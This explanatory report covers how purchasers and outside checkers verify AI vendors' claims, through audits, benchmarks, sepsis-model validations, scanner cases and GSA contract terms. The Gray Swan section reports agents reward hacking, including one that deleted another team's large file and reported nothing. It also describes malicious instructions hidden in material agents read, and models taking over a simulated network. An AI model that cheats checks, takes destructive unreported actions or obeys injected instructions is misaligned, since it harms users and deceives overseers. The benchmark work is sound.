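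Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, a broader power than the October terms describe. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

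METR limited the damage by listing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. That makes its report much more useful than an edited one that looks complete. In the terms of Brundage and colleagues, METR took less on trust from the company, but the public had to take more on trust from METR, and more than METR itself thinks ideal.

A second organisation, SecureBio, reviewed the section on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's February report. It had the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible catastrophic risk from known weapons, and that the risk from new kinds of weapons was low, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review.

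All the reviewers broadly agreed with Anthropic's ratings. This could mean the ratings are sound, or that checkers who start from a company's own argument tend to reach a similar conclusion. METR criticized the monitoring and the "factor of 2" wording, which suggests that it, at least, wasn't just approving what it read. It is also easier to agree with a developer when the risk is low. None of these checkers has yet had to publish a finding that would make a developer give up a major release.

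### Government testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, whose own security test went wrong in July, is more independent of the developers than any embedded team. The British government funds it, and it employs its own testers and builds its own test networks. It still depends on developers for some of its most useful tests, because only they can supply a model with the safeguards switched off. It also helps fund METR, so the two organisations aren't entirely separate sources of evidence.

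On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitates a well-protected company, and its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run that finished, and they did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

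OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute judged that the result supported that rating. The check therefore confirmed a vendor's claim that its product is dangerous, which is easier to establish than a claim that it is safe.

The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. That mistake makes the result weaker evidence of what the models could do from outside the network. To judge the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader would need to know whether the older model had the same extra access. The institute disclosed the error itself, as a purchaser should hope any checker would.

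In the United States, government testing is less clearly independent. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security. The center also describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that might make it hard for the center to criticize the companies.

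### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that they agreed to set up:

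- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The last layer resembles NASA's practice of escalating unresolved issues to higher management. It could prevent a repeat of what happened at Boeing if the auditor can reach the committee without going through the managers responsible for a release.

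The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The government task force that oversees it has no statutory authority either, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects more specifically that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise with either a thorough examination or a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave companies to decide details that all three kinds of independence depend on.

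The auditor's task is also limited to verification. It has to find out whether the company's controls work, and the company designs those controls. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control works as intended even if the company had set its standards too low.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

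The auditors will start a month before the companies must have standards for them to check, which is a little awkward. The early start could be useful if the auditors help to expose gaps in the drafts. But an auditor who helps to write a standard will find it harder to criticise later, which is the conflict that worries Desai. Anthropic and OpenAI could arguably say that they have already met the December deadline with their existing evaluators.

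### What an assessment has to cover

Brundage and colleagues argue that outside assessment would make AI safer for users, let the industry improve its standards as evidence from real use comes in, and give buyers the confidence to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Anthropic hopes that it will narrow the gap between what outsiders understand about a company's systems and what the company knows. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, accepts part of this case. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise than an internal review.

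The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

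The third of these warnings is the easiest to overlook. A company can show an audit certificate to customers, journalists and perhaps a court, even if the audit covered very little. Customers may then ask fewer questions than they would about an unaudited product.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, doubts that the field is ready for words like "auditing". Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is very young, and that companies don't make standard, structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment test might only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore thinks developers should publish more of their evidence so that many people can debate it, instead of asking a few trusted checkers for a verdict. METR's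 heavily redacted November report shows why this matters, though some evidence, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, would be dangerous to publish.

Judged by the centre's conditions, the checks of 2026 leave an obvious gap for most purchasers. METR studied misalignment and the speed of research, SecureBio studied weapons, and the British institute's December report covered hacking. These are sensible priorities for organisations trying to prevent a catastrophe, but none of the findings bears directly on whether an assistant will give a child an adult's dose.

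The checkers also mostly examined models, while a hospital buys a product built around one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about AI agents in remarks that EconoTimes reported. A weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one. Someone therefore has to test the finished product, with the vendor's software and filters in place.

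## What have purchasers and product testers found when they checked vendors' claims?

The best-known case of purchasers testing a finished AI product involves a program that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. Hospitals want early warning because delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% rise in deaths.

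### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

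In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model set off alerts for 18% of all hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The paper got a lot of attention because hundreds of hospitals were already relying on the product.

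In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give three likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and outsiders' results. First, the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards looks accurate in a test but gives the doctor no new information. Second, the definition of sepsis behind Epic's figures wasn't based on clinical criteria. Hospital billing codes, for example, record what the hospital charged for, which can differ from what was wrong with the patient and when it began. Third, a model built on some hospitals' patients may work less well on patients at other hospitals.

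*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version varied widely, with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's range. A hospital that had read only Epic's figures would have expected too much of the model, though the Michigan study alone might have led it to expect too little.

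### A second version that matched the vendor's figures

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues learned these figures from Epic staff in an online meeting in February 2025, so a hospital without such contacts might have struggled to find them.

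Wong and colleagues then tested the new version at four health systems that had bought it, using 227,091 patient visits. They set the alert threshold at each site so the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
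| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The results broadly confirm Epic's claim. They were just below the company's range at one site, within it at another and above it at two. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. The confirmation is more convincing because Wong was also first author on the 2021 study that embarrassed the company.

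But the AUROC alone leaves out most of what a hospital needs to know. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and no one could have predicted this from Epic's published accuracy. The AUROC also doesn't show how many alerts will be false. Out of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who didn't develop it, so only about one in eight flagged patients developed sepsis.

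The last column of the table matters too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases. Both percentages are correct, but a manager planning nurse staffing for night shifts needs the 42% figure.

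The result also depends on how performance is measured. Michigan's 0.82 comes from treating each patient's whole visit as one prediction. When Wong and colleagues instead measured how well each individual score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the same model got 0.75 on the same patients. A purchaser comparing two vendors' figures should first check that both vendors measured performance the same way.

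The study is circular in a way that is hard to avoid. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. The model was already in use, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order both, which could have made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the hospitals' sepsis rates didn't change noticeably and the old version had already been sending alerts. They also compared the model's timing with the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas the old version did badly on this comparison.

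All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results provide little evidence of how well it works at hospitals that use it unadjusted. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original. If a hospital hears that researchers have validated "the Epic sepsis model", it should therefore check which version it runs. Wong and colleagues also note that hospitals commonly adopt such prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

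### An office assistant in the British government

Some government departments have run their own tests. In 2025, Britain's Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, after giving staff 1,000 licences for three months. In timed tasks, staff with the assistant summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than staff without it, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no good evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

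Earlier that year, a trial with 20,000 civil servants had reported that the same product saved 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since people can save time on emails without their department producing more. A finance team and a press office could reasonably use the smaller study to make opposite decisions about buying the product, which they couldn't do from a single average. Neither trial was mainly about safety, though the spreadsheet errors could matter a great deal to someone setting a budget.

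### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. It told schools in its marketing that the scanners would detect weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, be more accurate than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

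The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive advertising, began investigating in October 2023. Its complaint alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, and had often flagged harmless items. The complaint also disputed the company's claim that its product was a weapons detector and not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal.

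Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what a vendor claims, what was tested, and whether the two match. A school could have found a mismatch here before running any tests, because weapons include ceramic knives, which a scanner that responds only to metal can't detect. One missed knife is enough to disprove the claim that the scanner detects all weapons. Testing whether it works better than a metal detector takes more work, because somebody has to send the same people and bags through both and count each machine's misses and false alarms.

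Both counts are necessary because adjusting a scanner to reduce one kind of error increases the other. A school that makes its scanner more sensitive to catch more knives will also stop more pupils who are carrying laptops. A vendor could honestly demonstrate excellent detection at one setting and very few false alarms at another.

The company and the FTC agreed to a settlement on 26 November 2024, and the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) asked a federal court to approve it. The order forbids Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons and requires it to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The complaint also covered claims that were merely unsupported, as the law blog Inside Global Tech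 explains. Purchasers can likewise ask a vendor for the evidence behind a claim without first showing that the claim is false.

Before the settlement, schools could have consulted an outside test of Evolv's scanner, but the published report left out how often it missed large knives. A centre for stadium security at the University of Southern Mississippi had tested the scanner in 2021 and published a favourable report. In November 2022 the BBC revealed that, according to a private version, the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM, a trade publication that covers security equipment, accused Evolv of helping to shape the public version. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but even the lower figure would have mattered to a school considering the scanner.

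There is a fair argument for not publishing exactly which weapons get past a scanner, since an attacker could use the information. But that doesn't justify withholding it from a school that is about to buy the scanner and could promise to keep it confidential. When a vendor cites an outside test, a purchaser should ask the tester directly for the full report, and ask whether the vendor saw or changed the text before publication.

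Many schools kept their scanners after the settlement, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. An investment fund linked to Hunterbrook held Evolv shares at the time, so Hunterbrook had a reason to emphasise loyal customers. Still, a school might sensibly decide that a scanner that misses some knives is better than no scanner. To decide where to post its guards, the school needs to know how many knives the scanner misses.

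### Hidden tests of face recognition

Schools had to rely on a test that few people could see in full, but buyers of face recognition software can use better tests, which the US standards institute NIST runs continuously and any vendor can enter. The programme grew out of evaluations of government-funded prototypes for the Defense Department's counterdrug work. Vendors around the world now submit their software voluntarily, according to the defence electronics association AFCEA.

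Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* lists two kinds of error as the key results that NIST measures. The software makes a false match when it decides that two different people are the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. Reporting both prevents a vendor from advertising a low rate of one error achieved by accepting a high rate of the other.

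Two features make the tests hard to game. The first is that vendors don't see the test images, so they can't train on them or adjust their software to particular faces. For the *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*, NIST used data that developers had never seen, and it still keeps its main image collections private. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers.

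The second is a limit on how often a developer can try. On the main tests, NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four calendar months. Without a limit, a vendor could enter dozens of slightly different versions and advertise the one that happened to score highest. If the versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of three would on average score 0.85 standard deviations above their true level, and the best of 100 about 2.5. NIST's image collections are large enough to keep these chance differences small, but a purchaser's own test of a few hundred cases is not. A vendor that is allowed to rerun a failed test with one new version after another gradually gains the same advantage.

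The first feature would be difficult to copy for most AI assistants. The strongest models run on their developers' own computers, so the developer receives every test question the first time anyone uses it. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the tester then has to trust the developer to comply, which NIST doesn't need to do.

Even a very good hidden test leaves a purchaser with a lot to find out. Suppose NIST measures a false match rate of one in a million for a face recognition program. At an airport gate that compares each traveller with one passport photograph, the program would wrongly accept about one random impostor in a million. A police force might use the same program to compare a face from a shop's camera with 10 million stored photographs. If every comparison has the same error rate, that search would produce about ten false matches, any of which could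 lead to an innocent person's arrest.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. In December 2019, NIST reported how the errors of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms varied with people's age, sex and race or country of birth. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A city with a large Asian population would therefore have learned very little from an overall score.

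NIST tests what the vendor sends, which may be a prototype or a newer version than the one on sale. It doesn't test the purchaser's cameras or lighting, or the threshold that the purchaser's staff choose. Taking part is voluntary, so a vendor with poor software can stay away. A purchaser should ask for the name and date of the submission the vendor cites, and for written confirmation that the product contains the same software. It can then spend its own testing budget on its cameras, its staff and the people they will be looking at.

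### Public comparisons of AI agents

Public comparisons of this kind are starting to appear for AI agents. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website with results from 17 safety benchmarks. Like NIST, Gray Swan keeps the test items private. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly, or violates a limit it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which the tester asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone.

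Gray Swan tested 20 models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. No purchaser could have learned this from the vendors, who don't test one another's products in the same scenarios. A company choosing between those two models for unsupervised work can rely on the ranking even if the exact numbers are off, because the gap is so wide.

The scores in between are harder to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which is also uncertain. The difference between these two scores isn't a good reason for a purchaser to pay much more for either model.

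The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, set in 11 environments, and the published rate is the average across the scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of its runs of every scenario. A company whose daily work resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than its score suggests. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, and a purchaser should check those before the ranking.

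As with reworded test messages, repeating a scenario adds little evidence about other situations. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of a purchaser's tasks, a model that never cheated in any of them could still be prone to cheating in up to about 11% of the kinds of task it would meet. They aren't a random sample, because Gray Swan wrote them, and it's possible that none of them resemble a hospital's inbox.

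A purchaser should also ask how the testers decided that an agent had cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that testers usually rely on people or AI models to judge this, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds a tempting shortcut into each task so that a program can detect whether the agent took it. Like planting drafts with known dosing errors, this method tests only for the problems that somebody thought to plant.

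The ranking also depends on the hazard. For another benchmark, Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance of being compromised within 15 different attacks. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the chance was 94.3%. The hospital's assistant reads whatever patients send it, so it would be exposed to attacks like these every day. The hospital should therefore give this benchmark more weight than the one on cheating, which matters most for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

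Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private testing to the developers it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a new model. The company therefore has the same mixed incentives as an auditor that hopes for more work from the firms it audits. Publishing the data helps because outsiders can check the results for favouritism, although they can't rerun private scenarios.

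### Why a purchaser's results differ from a vendor's

A product can perform worse than its vendor's figures suggest even when no one has lied. *Transforming sepsis management* attributes the uneven performance of medical AI to differences between hospitals in their patients, their practices and the quality of their data. For example, a sepsis model has more data to work with at a hospital that orders blood tests quickly. Tests may also define success differently, as they did for Epic's first version, and purchasers may choose settings that change the product. Vendors also choose which results to advertise, so a company that has tested its product at ten hospitals can truthfully publish only the three best results.

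A local test deals with most of these problems because it uses the purchaser's own operating conditions, settings and definition of a good result, but its sample may be too small. Michigan had tens of thousands of patient visits and researchers who knew how to analyse them. A rural hospital might see 50 cases of sepsis in a year. If the model caught 30 of them, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The hospital would do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals, or to use a larger study for the overall accuracy and test only what is specific to it, such as its alert threshold.

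Published cases probably make vendors look worse than they are. Journals and newspapers want to hear from a hospital that finds a product failing, while a hospital that confirms the vendor's claims usually just keeps using the product. Suppose 100 hospitals test a product and 20 find that it falls short. If half of those 20 publish their results, and one in 20 of the other 80 does, readers will see ten failures and four successes. They might conclude that the product fails at 71% of hospitals, when the true figure is 20%. The FTC adds to the imbalance because it doesn't bring cases against companies whose scanners work as advertised.

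Some failures also stay hidden. A purchaser may not want to admit that it bought the wrong product, and its contract may not give it the right to run tests or publish the results. Nobody has counted the unpublished tests of either kind, so the Epic and Evolv cases can show how a vendor's claim goes wrong, but not how often that happens.

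## How can a purchaser write independent checking into an AI contract?

Suppose a state agency decides about 100,000 benefit claims a year and wants to buy an AI agent to help. The agent would read each claim, look up the claimant's records and draft a decision for a caseworker to approve or change. If the caseworker approved a wrong refusal, a family might be unable to pay its rent.

The agency is in a weak position to check this product. The vendor sells the same agent to many customers, has little reason to change it for one, and can afford to lose the sale. Few of the agency's staff know how to test AI, and even the vendor may not know much about how the underlying model works, because another company probably developed it. The agency will have even less bargaining power once its caseworkers depend on the agent, so it needs to secure the right to check the agent before it signs the contract.

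### Terms that make checking possible

| The agency's weakness | Term to ask for | What the agency could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| It has seen only the vendor's own test results | The right to test the live product and publish the results | Have a checker run past claims through the agent |
| It can't examine the model | Access to evidence, including failed tests and records of the agent's actions | See whether the agent opened a claimant's payslips before refusing the claim |
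| It may never hear about failures elsewhere | Incident reports by a fixed deadline, covering other customers too | Look for the same fault in its own decisions |
| The vendor can change the product at any time | Notice of changes, and access to the old and new versions together | Compare the two before caseworkers switch |
| Its staff come to rely on the product | The right to suspend use, and help with leaving | Stop a faulty agent without losing its records |

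The contract should let the agency, or a checker it chooses, test the same configuration that caseworkers use. Under a vaguer right to "evaluate the product", the vendor could offer a demonstration copy with different settings. The contract should also explicitly permit simulated attacks. Many vendors forbid customers from trying to bypass safeguards, and a checker who did so without permission could get the agency's account blocked.

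Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. A reasonable compromise would give the vendor 30 days before publication to comment and fix any security hole, but no veto. If the vendor refuses, the agency should at least keep the right to share results with other public purchasers.

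An agency that can get only one of these terms should probably choose the right to test the live product. Regular tests would reveal some of the changes and failures the vendor didn't report, whereas a promise of notice is hard to enforce if the agency can't find out what changed.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has written many of these terms into a standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's internal use of AI.

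GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy it can apply before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that each deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officials can also add such terms to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", so a purchaser that leaves testing rights out of the original contract may have to give the vendor something in return for adding them later, as is generally required.

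The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button, according to the law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Without such a rule, an employee who clicked "I agree" might give away rights that the agency's lawyers had negotiated.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends much of the clause to private buyers, adds that the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as its users have it, and that the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the system in that form is a real improvement on testing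 the model alone. But a program can check whether a draft quotes the right income limit much more easily than whether its reasons are fair, so the benefits agency should also secure the right to have people grade the drafts.

The government can suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which could have led to disputes over whether the vendor had fixed the problem. Under the final wording, an agency can suspend the model on a suspicion that would take months to prove.

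The vendor must also report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less truthful or worse at its job. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects the vendor found. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive long after the change itself. Suppose a vendor updates the benefits agent on 1 March, realises on 1 May that the agent has been misreading payslips, and tells the agency on 8 May. The vendor will have met its deadline, but the agency will have processed nearly 19,000 claims in the meantime.

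The vendor also judges whether a change is harmful enough to report. A vendor that rarely tests its product will identify few harmful changes and send few notices, which could make it look more reliable than a careful competitor. Even a vendor acting in good faith might not report an update that improves the agent's average score but makes it worse on claims from self-employed people. A purchaser who copies this term should ask for notice of every change to the model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguards. If that produces too many notices, the vendor could list minor changes monthly.

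Before withdrawing or replacing a model, the vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the successor alongside the old one. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava warns against reading this as a guarantee of access. Vendors number their own versions, so a purchaser should define what makes a version "major".

If another company controls the withdrawal, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. That notice can be short. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November. A vendor that took 40 days to rebuild its product around the replacement would leave its customers three weeks for testing. OpenAI also planned to shut down its evaluation tools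 on 30 November, so a customer that tested with them would have had to find new ones during those weeks.

For AI agents, the vendor must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which models it used and which sources it retrieved. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it is still useful evidence. If the agent drafts a refusal based on the claimant's income, and the summary shows that it never opened the payslips, the caseworker knows not to trust that reason.

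A contractor has 72 hours to tell the government about a material violation of the clause. This duty may not cover a harmful mistake, because an agent could wrongly refuse hundreds of claims without the vendor breaking any rule. The benefits agency should define an incident by its effect on claimants, for example as any fault that may have caused ten or more wrong decisions.

If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order the agency could recover at most $500,000, so it should estimate the cost of switching before it signs. When the contract ends, the contractor must also permanently delete government data, including copies and any model weights it adjusted using that data, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A benefits agency should use that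 exception, or export its records before they are deleted, because a claimant may appeal months later.

### Objections from vendors and civil liberties groups

GSA made several concessions to vendors before it issued the clause. An early draft would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities and let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft dropped both provisions, exempted trade secrets from the documentation vendors had to provide, and gave vendors a chance to fix a problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

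Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August, partly because the draft might have excluded open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, objected that the duties a contractor would have to pass on to its suppliers were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the vendor, so nobody can make it send notices. PSC also asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden.

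The final clause passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this principle, which makes sense for protecting data but weakens the agency's access to information about the model. If a vendor runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer never handles the agency's data, so the clause gives it no duties to the agency, even though it may know more than anyone about the model's faults.

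*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but thought parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Civil liberties groups worried more about what the government might test for. Corynne McSherry of the EFF said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts did, but still left some.

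This vagueness is also a practical problem for purchasers. A vendor can prepare for a test with known criteria and include the cost in its price, but it can't do the same for "other factors determined by the Government". GSA buys so much that many vendors will accept the risk anyway, but a state agency that copied the wording might get fewer bids or higher prices. The agency should publish its criteria, such as the maximum rate of wrongful refusals, and keep only the test cases secret.

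### How long a test result lasts after an update

A test result applies to the version that the checker tested. After an update to conventional software, engineers use regression testing, rerunning earlier tests to see whether the update broke anything. They can save time by tracing which parts of the program the update affects. The Shuttle's checkers, for example, could concentrate on the small share of code that each release changed and the parts that depended on it.

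That shortcut doesn't work for a new version of an AI model. Retraining can change all the weights at once, so a checker can't pick out an unchanged part and assume it behaves as before. A model may also give different answers to the same question, so a single new failure could be chance. The checker should run both versions on the same cases and repeat the important ones several times.

Suppose that a checker runs 1,000 past claims through the old and new versions of the benefits agent:

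| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 983 | 7 |
| **Old version wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The old version made ten errors and the new one made nine, but seven of the nine are errors the old version did not make. If five of those seven involve self-employed claimants, the agency should keep their claims away from the new version until the vendor fixes the problem.

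The cases where the versions disagree also help show whether the overall error rate has changed. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The new version would then do worse on 12 or more of 15 disagreements only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that it is worse.

Some of the cases should be new each time, and someone has to grade them before the evaluation window closes. If grading each draft takes half an hour, 500 drafts take 250 hours. Two people could finish within GSA's 30-day window for a major version, but not within the 15 days for a minor one.

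A new model version is only one of the events that should trigger a recheck:

| Event | What may have changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | Any of the agent's behaviour | Old and new versions on the same claims, plus fresh claims |
| New tools or permissions | The harm that a mistake can do | The integrity level, the limits on the agent and its resistance to attacks |
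| New users or kinds of claims | The operating conditions | A sample from the new group |
| New benefit rules | The right answers | The answer key, then every kind of claim that the rules affect |
| An incident | Confidence in earlier results | The cause, similar claims, and why the earlier tests missed it |

Changes to permissions are easy to overlook because the model may stay the same. If the vendor lets the agent email employers to confirm a claimant's wages, the agent's error rate might not change. But a mistake that used to produce a bad draft could now reveal to an employer that an employee has claimed disability benefits.

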